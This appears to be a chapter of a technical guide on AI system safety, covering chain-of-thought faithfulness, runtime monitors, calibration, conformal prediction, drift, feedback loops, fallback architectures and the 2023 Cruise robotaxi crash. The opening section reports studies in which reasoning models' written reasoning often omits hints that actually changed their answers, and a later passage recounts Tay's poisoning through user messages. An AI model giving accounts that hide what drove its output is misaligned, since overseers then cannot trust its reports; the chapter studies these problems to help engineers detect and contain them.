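Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like an explanation, and developers can read it without extra work. It is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the answer.

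*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with published parameters to see whether their written reasoning acknowledged hints that changed their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or a supposed answer key. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. When the hint was a user's opinion, the rate across all models was only 53.9%. The type of training predicted the rate better than the size of the model.

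By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission, but the answers may omit it simply because they are shorter than the reasoning. Either way, if a company stores only the final answers, its engineers lose most of the evidence.

The exact percentages are uncertain. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses tests with small models to make a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so a search for the hint's wording can misjudge it. For example, a model might follow a professor's suggestion and then list the real considerations that made the suggestion persuasive.

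This point about the meaning of "faithful" is fair, but it is less useful to an engineer. If the professor's opinion changed the answer and the text does not mention it, anyone relying on the text will miss that influence. The reasoning still helps with finding faults, because a statement such as "the answer key says B" is a strong lead, though the absence of such a statement is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

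A model's written explanation may not give the real reason for its decision, but engineers can test it by changing only the feature they suspect. Suppose a model that ranks job applicants writes that it rejected a candidate for lack of experience, and the engineers suspect that the CV's unusual layout was the cause. They can put the same text into a standard layout, run the model many times on both versions, and compare the rankings.

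## Detecting in operation when an output should not be trusted

Once the X-ray system is in use, the nurse sees a score for each patient but has no laboratory result to compare it with, and for patients who are not flagged, no result will ever arrive. A runtime monitor must therefore use indirect signs that a score may be wrong. It can check the model's confidence, whether several models agree, whether the image resembles the training data, and whether the images or scores are changing over time. When the monitor raises an alarm, a fallback takes over, such as a radiologist reading the image.

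### Calibrated confidence

The easiest warning sign to obtain is the model's own score. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the disease is present, so that 80% of patients with a score of 0.8 have tuberculosis. A monitor could then send scores between, for example, 0.3 and 0.7 to a radiologist, because the model's predictions are least certain in that range.

Neural networks often need a correction before their scores can be read this way. The usual one, temperature scaling, divides the number *z* that the network computes just before the final score by a constant *T*:

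score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*/*T*</sup>)

For *z* = 4, the score is 98% with *T* = 1 and 88% with *T* = 2. Developers choose the *T* that best fits a set of labelled cases. This correction makes the scores match the actual rate of tuberculosis more closely, but it does not make the model better at finding the disease, because it leaves the ranking of patients by score unchanged.

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Testers group the outputs by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps. If a group has an average confidence of 90% but only 80% of its answers are correct, its gap is 10 percentage points. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, warns that the result can be biased and depends on how testers form the groups. A model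 can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. If 2% of the patients in the clinics had tuberculosis, a program that gave every patient a 2% chance of having it would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help doctors tell which patients were sick.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score does little to identify individual confident errors. If a patient's lungs look normal, the model will assign a high probability that the patient is healthy. It will be right for most such patients, but the few who are ill will also be rated as very likely healthy.

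### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately on the same task, each from different random starting values. Suppose five networks score the same X-ray 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The spread shows that the networks learned different rules, which disagree on this image. The average alone would not show this, because 0.59 looks like an ordinary uncertain score. A monitor can raise an alarm when the spread exceeds a set limit.

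Running five networks takes five times as much computation as running one. The check also misses any error that the networks share. If all five learned from images in which a printed letter predicts tuberculosis, they will probably give the same wrong answer.

Developers can apply the same idea to a language model by asking it a question several times and comparing the meaning of the answers. This check will miss a misconception that the model repeats every time. The model's own confidence is not a dependable substitute, because training on people's preferences worsens calibration in models of all sizes, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

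### How confidence behaves when the data shift

Developers usually calibrate a model on data like its training data, but a monitor matters most when the data are different. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how reliable models' confidence remains under such shifts. It tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted photographs. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted photographs, but its calibration error rose significantly as the distortion increased. Ensembles remained the most reliable, and most of their advantage came from the first five networks. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration under medium or strong distortion, so the advantage did not come from size alone. With most methods, digit classifiers still gave confident answers for images that contained no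 digits.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that older networks become more overconfident as images get worse, while current ones tend to be underconfident on familiar images and become better calibrated, or slightly overconfident, on distorted ones. A clinic using a current model could therefore see better calibration on a poor scanner than on a good one, even though the model makes more mistakes on the poor scanner's images.

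Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, one of which used chest X-rays from different scanners and patient populations. Models that started from a large pre-trained network were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. For single models, the most effective correction was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, equal to about 10% of the original set. This reduced overconfidence on shifted data but often made calibration worse on familiar data, including in the X-ray task. For ensembles, it was better to calibrate each network separately before averaging, without the textures.

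Temperature scaling alone fails when the data in operation differ from the data used to fit it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, one model's calibration error under cloud cover was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. The developers had fitted the scaling constant on clear images, so it did not account for the effect of clouds.

A change in how common the disease is also distorts the scores, but developers can correct this with a formula if sick and healthy patients otherwise look the same as before:

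new odds = old odds × (new odds of disease ÷ old odds of disease)

Suppose half the patients in the calibration data had tuberculosis, compared with 2% in the clinics. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying 4 by 0.02/0.98, the odds of tuberculosis in the clinics, gives odds of about 0.08, or a probability of 7.5%. A nurse who read the 0.8 as the patient's probability of tuberculosis would overestimate the risk tenfold.

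This formula isn't enough for portable machines, which change the images themselves, so the developers need new labelled cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a study in which as few as 50 labelled cases restored most of the lost calibration. Fifty would not be enough in the clinics, because 50 patients there include, on average, one with tuberculosis.

### Split conformal prediction

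Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, instead of a single answer with a confidence score. The "split" version works with any model and uses labelled cases held out from training. Researchers already apply conformal prediction in medicine. For example, *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies it to radiation doses.

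Suppose the developers set aside 99 patients with known diagnoses and accept an error rate of 10%. For each patient, they calculate how badly the model's output fits the true diagnosis, as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that diagnosis. A sick patient with a tuberculosis score of 0.8 gets a misfit of 0.2. They then sort the 99 misfits from smallest to largest and choose a cut-off by the rule in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), where *n* is the number of cases and *α* the permitted error rate:

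position of the cut-off = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*) = 100 × 0.9 = 90

The cut-off is the 90th smallest misfit. If it is 0.7, then for a new patient the software includes every diagnosis whose misfit would be at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3.

| Tuberculosis score of the new patient | Diagnoses in the set |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Healthy |
| 0.60 | Healthy, tuberculosis |
| 0.90 | Tuberculosis |

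A set with both diagnoses shows that the model cannot decide, so the system can send that image to a radiologist.

The proof needs only one assumption, exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains as meaning that the order of the cases makes no difference to their joint distribution. If all 100 misfits, old and new, are ranked by size, the new patient's is then equally likely to have any rank. In 90 of those ranks, it is no larger than the cut-off, so the set contains the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce many sets that contain both diagnoses.

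The guarantee is an average over patients and over possible sets of 99 calibration cases. For a particular set, the true rate will usually lie between about 84% and 95%. Using more calibration cases narrows this range.

A more serious problem is that the 10% error rate is an average over all patients. Only 200 of the 10,000 people whom the clinics screen each year have tuberculosis, and the error rate allows 1,000 wrong sets, so the system could miss all 200 and still meet its guarantee. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that correct coverage for each kind of case is a stronger requirement than correct coverage on average. The developers can meet part of this requirement by calculating a separate cut-off from 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis. The sets would then include tuberculosis for 90% of patients who have it, on average, but collecting the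 99 cases would take the clinics about six months.

The guarantee no longer holds when the data shift, because hospital patients and clinic patients are no longer exchangeable. If a quarter of the patients on portable machines had a misfit above the hospital cut-off of 0.7, the sets would contain the true diagnosis only 75% of the time. The software would still display "90%", because the calculation does not use the new patients' true diagnoses. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee for such cases, which lowers the promised rate by an extra loss term. The developers would have to know how far the data can shift to calculate that term.

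A system with several steps needs a guarantee that covers all of them together. If a language model first extracts symptoms from a nurse's notes and then suggests a diagnosis, and each step is right 90% of the time, both may be right only 80% of the time. *PASC* (2026) adapts split conformal prediction to provide such a guarantee.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far a new image is from the training data. A common method describes each image by a list of numbers, either simple image statistics or values from inside the network, and calculates the Mahalanobis distance. This is the number of standard deviations between the image and the training average, after allowing for features that vary together. If an X-ray's contrast is three standard deviations below average and its sharpness is one below, and the two features are unrelated, the distance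 is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. *AT-CXR* (2025), a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, combines this distance with the classifier's confidence.

These two checks complement each other. A detector can flag an image from an unfamiliar scanner even if the model is confident, but it will miss an image that looks typical and is hard to read, such as one from a familiar scanner that shows a faint lesion.

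OpenOOD is the standard benchmark for such detectors. It tests them on "near" images, which show unfamiliar objects in a style similar to the photographs the classifier was trained on, and on "far" images, such as pictures of textures, which look very different. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods and found no overall winner. Some methods that led on large photographs did poorly on small ones.

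Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested 11 current detectors on 11 ImageNet classifiers. Their own detector did best, with an average AUC of 0.82 on near images and 0.94 on far ones. Despite these scores, the detectors missed 60% to 77% of near images and 29% to 57% of far ones when the researchers allowed false alarms on 5% of familiar images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector that also uses text descriptions. It reached AUCs of 0.84 on one near collection and 0.97 on one far collection, so near images remain difficult for that approach too.

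Published scores can also be too high because some developers tune a detector on unfamiliar images and then test it on other images from the same collection. When Lee and Kang repeated this with a detector that had an AUC of 0.99 on ImageNet, the AUC fell to 0.92 on collections not seen during tuning. On a benchmark of smaller photographs, it fell from 0.95 to 0.75. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. Tuning a single constant on a designated validation collection did not cause such a drop.

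It is also unclear what should count as a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues argue that a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a detector should not flag it. When they counted such flags as errors, the AUC of most detectors on near images fell by more than 10 points out of 100. In the screening clinics, however, the model misses more patients on low-contrast images, so flagging them would be useful. To decide which changes deserve an alarm, the developers should measure which ones lower the model's sensitivity, and then test the detector on those. They can, for example, leave images from one hospital's machine out of the training data and check whether the detector flags them. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) offers public benchmarks for medical images, but they cannot replace a test on the clinics' own machines.

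### Drift over time

Some changes are too small to notice in a single image but clear in a month's data. Suppose X-ray contrast varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 units, and an ageing detector lowers the average by 3. The average of 800 X-rays, roughly a month's work, has a standard deviation of only about 0.35 units, so the drop is unmistakable. A drift statistic like this cannot show which patients received a wrong result, and it gives no warning until enough images have accumulated.

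The choice of statistic matters more than the choice of formula. Clinics that tracked the obvious statistic, the number of patients flagged, could miss the 30 additional sick people sent home each year on the portable machines. At the hospital figures, the system flags 1,160 patients a year, of whom 180 are sick and 980 are healthy. On the portable machines it flags 1,130, and a drop of 30 is hard to distinguish from the normal year-to-year variation of about 32.

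The laboratory results provide a better signal. The share of flagged patients who turn out to have tuberculosis falls from 15.5% to 13.3%, about twice the normal variation over a year. But it would also fall if tuberculosis became rarer. The clinics can count missed cases directly only by testing people the system did not flag. At the lower sensitivity, only about one in 177 of them has tuberculosis, so 500 extra tests would find about three cases, compared with one at the hospital figures, and that difference could easily be chance.

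Input statistics miss changes in how the images relate to disease. If more patients have HIV, more of the X-rays from people with tuberculosis may look nearly normal. The average image would hardly change, but the model would miss more tuberculosis cases. The developers therefore need both kinds of statistic, but they should limit how many they watch, because twenty monthly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, produce an average of one false alarm a month.

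### What the alarms cost

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 X-rays come from a scanner that was not in the training data. A monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It sends 67 X-rays to a radiologist, 18 from the unfamiliar scanner and 49 flagged by mistake, so only 27% of the flags are correct. Most flags are false, even though the monitor rarely flags a familiar image, because familiar images are so much more common.

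A catch rate of 90% is optimistic compared with the OpenOOD results. The table shows the same calculation with the rates of Lee and Kang's best detector, which are only a rough guide because they were measured on photographs.

| Catch rate | Real finds | False alarms | X-rays for the radiologist | Share of real finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (assumed) | 18 | 49 | 67 | 27% |
| 71% (far images) | 14 | 49 | 63 | 22% |
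| 40% (near images) | 8 | 49 | 57 | 14% |

With the assumed monitor, the clinics would send 670 X-rays a year to the radiologist, or two to three per working day. This is manageable for one health service but would be a heavy load for a distant hospital that serves 50 of them.

Even a radiologist who read all 670 X-rays that the monitor flags in a year, and never made a mistake, would find only about two tuberculosis patients whom the model had missed. Of these X-rays, 180 come from the unfamiliar scanner and 490 are false alarms. At a prevalence of 2%, the 180 include three or four people with tuberculosis, and a model with 75% sensitivity misses about one of them. The 490 include about ten, and the model, at 90% sensitivity, also misses about one. If the model missed every case on the unfamiliar scanner, the radiologist would find between four and five patients.

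Frequent false alarms also cause alarm fatigue, in which staff learn that most alarms are false and begin to dismiss them without a proper look. The first version of the Epic sepsis model put hospital staff in this position, because only about one in eight of its alerts was correct. If the radiologist missed the problem in a third of the correct alarms, the monitor's effective catch rate would fall from 90% to 60%. Testing the monitor alone cannot reveal this drop, so the developers should also record how often staff act on an alarm.

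Raising the alarm threshold reduces the workload but misses more unfamiliar images, so grouping the images is often better. Image files usually record which scanner took them, so the software can examine 20 X-rays from one scanner together and raise a single alarm if at least five look unfamiliar. Even if it recognised just 40% of an unfamiliar scanner's images as unfamiliar, it would detect the scanner about 95% of the time. A familiar scanner would trigger a false alarm in about 0.3% of groups, provided that errors on different images are independent. After an alarm, the health service would investigate one scanner instead of many separate X-rays. A list of tested scanner models would catch new machines even sooner, and the statistical check could then be used to find familiar machines that have deteriorated.

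### Feedback loops

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to limit feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. The best-studied example is predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to direct patrols. Police find more crime where they patrol, so the software uses the new records to direct them back to the same places.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated predictive policing using drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and the published algorithm of PredPol, a large supplier of such software. A national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. Lum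 and Isaac then assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to its data. Each day, the algorithm predicted a larger gap in crime between the targeted areas and the others.

The simulation shows how the algorithm responds to extra records, but the 20% is assumed, not measured from police behaviour. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, also pointed out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. PredPol also does not predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the feedback would occur with any crime records that patrols influence, even if the estimates of drug use were wrong.

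*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback loop as an urn containing red balls for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each day, an officer draws a ball to decide which area to visit, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, 11 of every 21 new balls are black on average. The officer then visits B more often, which adds black balls even faster. The paper proves that B eventually receives all the patrols, although the crime rates are almost equal.

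"Eventually" can be a very long time. With rates this close and a large, equal number of balls at the start, the number of black balls would have to grow about 31 billion-fold before B received 90% of the visits. The loop is much faster when the rates differ more or the system forgets old records. In a simulation with data from two Oakland areas, in which each record had a 1% chance of disappearing per round, all patrols ended up in one area within 1,000 days, although its correct share was 56.7%. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

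Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding records in proportion to how often the police visit an area. Suppose officers spend 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, and both have a crime rate of 10%. They record nine crimes in A and one in B. The software keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves an average of 0.9 records for each area. The correction moved the simulated patrols towards the correct shares, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy. It assumes that officers find crimes at the true rate wherever they go, which real records may not support.

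It also requires some visits to every area. The screening clinics never test patients without a flag, so they have no records of these patients to give extra weight. They would have to test a random sample of them. Testing 5% would add about 440 tests a year, an increase of roughly 40%. The tests would find two or three of the 50 missed cases, and each would count 20 times in training to represent the cases that weren't found.

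The developers also need test data that are never used for training and were not selected using the model's outputs. A second random sample of patients can serve this purpose. It has to include recent patients, because a test set from the year of release cannot show how well the model works with a scanner that arrived later.

Developers can use held-out data to gate updates, so that a new version goes into use only if it meets the required sensitivity and specificity on these data and performs no worse than earlier approved versions. *CARL-CXR* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models that learn from one hospital after another, notes that clinical models often need validation again after an update and can lose performance unexpectedly. A system that changes its parameters after every patient leaves no time for this testing, so developers should collect the changes and release them as numbered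 versions. Regulators also have rules on which updates need approval.

Checking a system before each update also protects against data poisoning. In 2016, users of an online message board flooded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with offensive messages, which became part of its training data. Within a day, Tay was producing similar messages and Microsoft had to suspend its account. Such a check could have stopped the new behaviour from reaching the public.

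If a bad update passes the gate, the developers need to be able to roll back to the previous version. They have to keep the old model together with its threshold and image-processing software, since a score of 0.6 may mean something different in each version. They also need a record of which data went into each update. Without it, they could restore the old model but would train the next one on the same misleading data.

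## Designing fallbacks, redundancy and stop functions

A monitor's alarm protects people only if something else can take over from the model. Developers have to choose that replacement in advance, and the choice depends mainly on what happens if the system simply stops.

### Stopping, reducing function or continuing in full

Stopping is right if it quickly brings the system to a low-harm state that can last until help arrives. A factory robot usually meets this condition, provided its brakes engage automatically when the power goes off. Otherwise, the arm could drop its load.

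Continuing with reduced function is better than stopping if stopping does harm and a simpler version of the task will do for a while. Suppose the X-ray software fails for a week, and the clinics see about 200 people that week, four of whom have tuberculosis. The nurses could take sputum samples only from people with symptoms, but would miss about two of the four. Sampling all 200 would find nearly all the cases but require 200 laboratory tests instead of the usual 23. The health service needs to choose between these options before any failure, because the laboratory has to keep capacity free for the tests.

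A system needs to keep working in full after a fault if it cannot reach a safe state in time, as with an airliner's flight controls over the ocean. This requires a spare channel that can do the whole task and a way to tell which channel has failed. The screening clinics don't need this, because a patient can usually wait a day for a result.

One machine can need all three responses. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, published its ranking of five degraded states as part of an accident investigation (Cruise, 2024).

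| State | Fault | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault that needs service | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and returns to base |
| 3 | Fault that puts driving performance at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the secondary system and steers away from places such as intersections |
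| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

These states cover faults inside the car. Separate rules determined what the car did after a collision, and in October 2023 those rules made an accident much worse.

### The architectures in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished, describes three ways to build such responses around an AI component. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand enters. It recommends an architecture that tolerates a failed model, rather than relying only on improving the model.

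In the first design, engineers add a backup that uses no AI, and a detector switches to it when the model's inputs, outputs or internal values look abnormal. The backup can be a simpler controller or a power cut. The detector may use AI, but then the engineers have to show that it is independent enough of the model it checks.

Another design lets the model control the system but adds a supervisor that keeps its outputs within limits. For example, if a model that controls an infusion pump outputs a dose of 12 units and the safe maximum for this patient is 8, the pump delivers 8. Very tight limits remove the benefit of using AI, because the supervisor then largely determines the output. A supervisor is useless for the X-ray model, because every score between 0 and 1 is a legitimate output and nobody can say which scores are safe for a patient without first solving the diagnostic task.

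The remaining design combines the outputs of several models, for instance by a vote. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft, called for such redundancy where neither a backup nor suitable limits exist. In the more flexible published report, any one of the designs can be sufficient, and engineers can combine them.

### Simplex and shielding

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, stands by. Decision logic continually checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety, and hands control to it just before that becomes impossible. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used the proven control laws of the older 747.

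The decision logic doesn't need to know why the complex controller is failing. For a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at speed *v*, with a switching delay *t* and braking deceleration *a*, it only has to check that:

distance to the obstacle ≥ *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 15 metres to stop: 5 during the delay and 10 while braking. If a wet road halves the deceleration, it needs 25 metres. A vehicle that still switches to the simple controller 15 metres from an obstacle would hit it, even though both the switching logic and the controller worked as designed.

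Shielding adapts this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues computed a "shield" from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield can either offer the learner only safe actions or replace any unsafe action it chooses. This protects the surroundings even during training, when the learner still makes many mistakes.

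Suppose a learner controls the valve of a 100-litre tank. An open valve adds up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay in position for three seconds after each change. A simple rule that checks only the next second would allow the learner to open the valve at 98 litres, and the tank could then overflow. A shield checks all three seconds and prevents the learner from opening the valve above 94 litres.

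If the pump actually delivers 3 litres per second, the tank can reach 103 litres despite the shield. With shielding, safety therefore depends on a model of the surroundings instead of on the learner, which nobody can fully verify. Engineers can at least measure and correct the model. Shielding works well for tanks and vehicles with known physics, but it is of little use where nobody can write such a model, as with an agent that negotiates by email.

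### Which AI may carry out a safety function

TR 5469 also gives an example scheme for deciding how much engineers can rely on an AI component. The first step is to identify what the component is used for. The table gives an invented example for each usage level.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make automatic decisions | A network that stops a robot when a person comes close |
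| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | A network that reports a worn brake to a technician |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that writes the code for an emergency stop |
| B2 | Helps only in development, without automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often the emergency stop has to act |
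| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it | A voice assistant on a separate computer |

The scheme then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional-safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods to reduce the risk enough, such as the statistical tests and runtime monitors described earlier. Nobody yet knows of methods that can reduce the risk enough for Class III. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software library that multiplies a neural network's numbers can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

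The report identifies no sufficient methods for Class III technology at levels A1 to C. At level D, engineers can use any class of technology and follow the existing standards. The component may keep learning during operation only at this level. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to build the safety function from conventional technology rather than a neural network.

However, a reliable emergency stop doesn't automatically put the rest of the machine at level D. The route planner remains at level C because unsafe planning would make the stop necessary more often, and the stop could fail each time. The border between Class II and Class III is also a matter of judgement, since it depends on whether engineers consider the available methods good enough.

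The scheme covers electrical and electronic protective systems, so it applies to the X-ray software only by analogy. The closest match is A1, because unflagged patients go home and nobody checks the decision.

The report contains no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing functional-safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, on requirements, became a registered project in May 2024. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, says engineers should use Part 1 alongside the functional-safety standards for their field. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* covers Part 2, the guidance, which a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional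 safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, had reached the committee-draft stage, and comments closed on 11 April 2026. The draft can still change, so manufacturers should not yet design products around its details.

### How much a backup helps

Suppose an AI component fails in 1% of demands, meaning the occasions on which it has to act. A monitor catches 90% of these failures, and the backup then works 99% of the time. The system fails if the monitor misses the failure, or if the monitor catches it and the backup fails too:

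0.01 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.00109, or about 0.11%

The backup reduces failures to about a ninth of the original rate. The monitor missed nearly all of those that remain. A perfect backup would lower the rate only to 0.10%, while a monitor that caught 99% of failures would lower it to 0.02%. The developers should therefore improve the monitor first.

This calculation leaves out false alarms, which replace a correct output with whatever the backup produces. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs and the backup fails 1% of the time, the total failure rate rises from 0.11% to 0.16%. If the backup fails 20% of the time, the total reaches 1.27%, which is worse than the AI component without a monitor. In this example, the backup has to work at least 85% of the time to reduce failures overall.

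The calculation also assumes that the backup is as reliable on difficult cases as on ordinary ones, which is doubtful if the backup is a radiologist reading the same blurred X-ray. If the backup worked only half the time on the cases the model fails on, the failure rate would be 0.55% even without false alarms. Repeating the X-ray before sending it would help more than finding a better radiologist.

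### When redundant channels fail together

Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a power cut or the same error in the training data:

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

The pair then fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. Common causes account for more than 99% of these failures, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help. Halving the share of common causes would halve the failure rate.

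TR 5469 therefore advises engineers to make redundant models different from each other. Separate teams can build them using different training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. For the X-ray model, a laboratory sputum test is a much better second channel than another image model, because poor image contrast cannot affect it.

Developers also have to decide what happens when channels disagree. If there are three, two can outvote a faulty third, but a disagreement between only two doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose the clinics run two X-ray models, each with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and flag a patient if either model does. If the models' errors were independent, the pair would miss 2 of the 200 people with tuberculosis instead of 20, but false flags would rise from 980 to about 1,860. If half of each model's misses were the same patients, because their X-rays look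 nearly normal, the pair would miss 10 or 11. The clinics would still have to pay for most of the extra laboratory tests.

Showing that two channels fail independently also takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that they fail together less than once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 30,000 demands without a joint failure. Testing each channel separately and multiplying their failure rates takes far fewer demands, but it assumes the independence that the test should establish.

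### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped 1.78 seconds later with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, it started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Pulling over was a safety function. After a collision, the software either kept the car in place or moved it out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where and how hard. The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis is an appendix to the report Cruise published, traced the wrong choice to the car's tracking data. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on detected only the woman's raised leg. The software calculated that she was beside the car, classed the impact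 as a side collision and pulled the car over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but because of an error in its map, the software did not register this.

The fallback thus relied on the same tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. A different safeguard ended the manoeuvre, and it worked because it did not depend on locating her. Her body held back a wheel, so the wheel-speed sensors registered a mismatch, which put the car into a degraded state. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without this safeguard, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

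Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The designers had specified a response that was wrong for this situation, so a second computer with the same software would have made the same choice. Cruise commissioned the investigation and blacked out parts of Exponent's analysis, so Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had to work from the published version. The sequence of movements is well documented, but outsiders cannot check all the reasoning about the software.

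After a failure, a self-driving car tries to reach a stable stop, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the name is too strong, because the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, and that it should briefly wait for a remote operator. Cruise's operators connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

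Moving a car with a person under it can kill her. That risk outweighs the reasons for pulling over quickly, which are that a stationary car can cause another crash and that San Francisco had criticised Cruise because its stranded cars blocked traffic and emergency crews. A wait of a few seconds hardly affects traffic. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

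Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units of the driving software. With the updated software, the car would have stayed where it was in the same situation. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven little more than five million miles in total. Even at the higher rate, there was a 61% chance that no such collision would occur over that distance. Ordinary driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the flaw, and engineers would have had to test for it deliberately, for example with a dummy lying in front of a test car.

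The human part of the fallback also failed. Cruise had a written procedure for serious accidents, but one employee told investigators that the response team had abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Koopman found no sign that Cruise's staff called the emergency services, though a bystander did. He recommends regular practice, which would also have shown that the procedure was too laborious to use.

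### How slowly people take over

Many fallback plans end with a person taking control. Researchers have studied this most closely in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle and then ask the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, almost all of them in driving simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report the average takeover time from that work as 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual experiments ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 76 metres in 2.72 seconds.

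Drivers were slower to take over when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the car alerted them with sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

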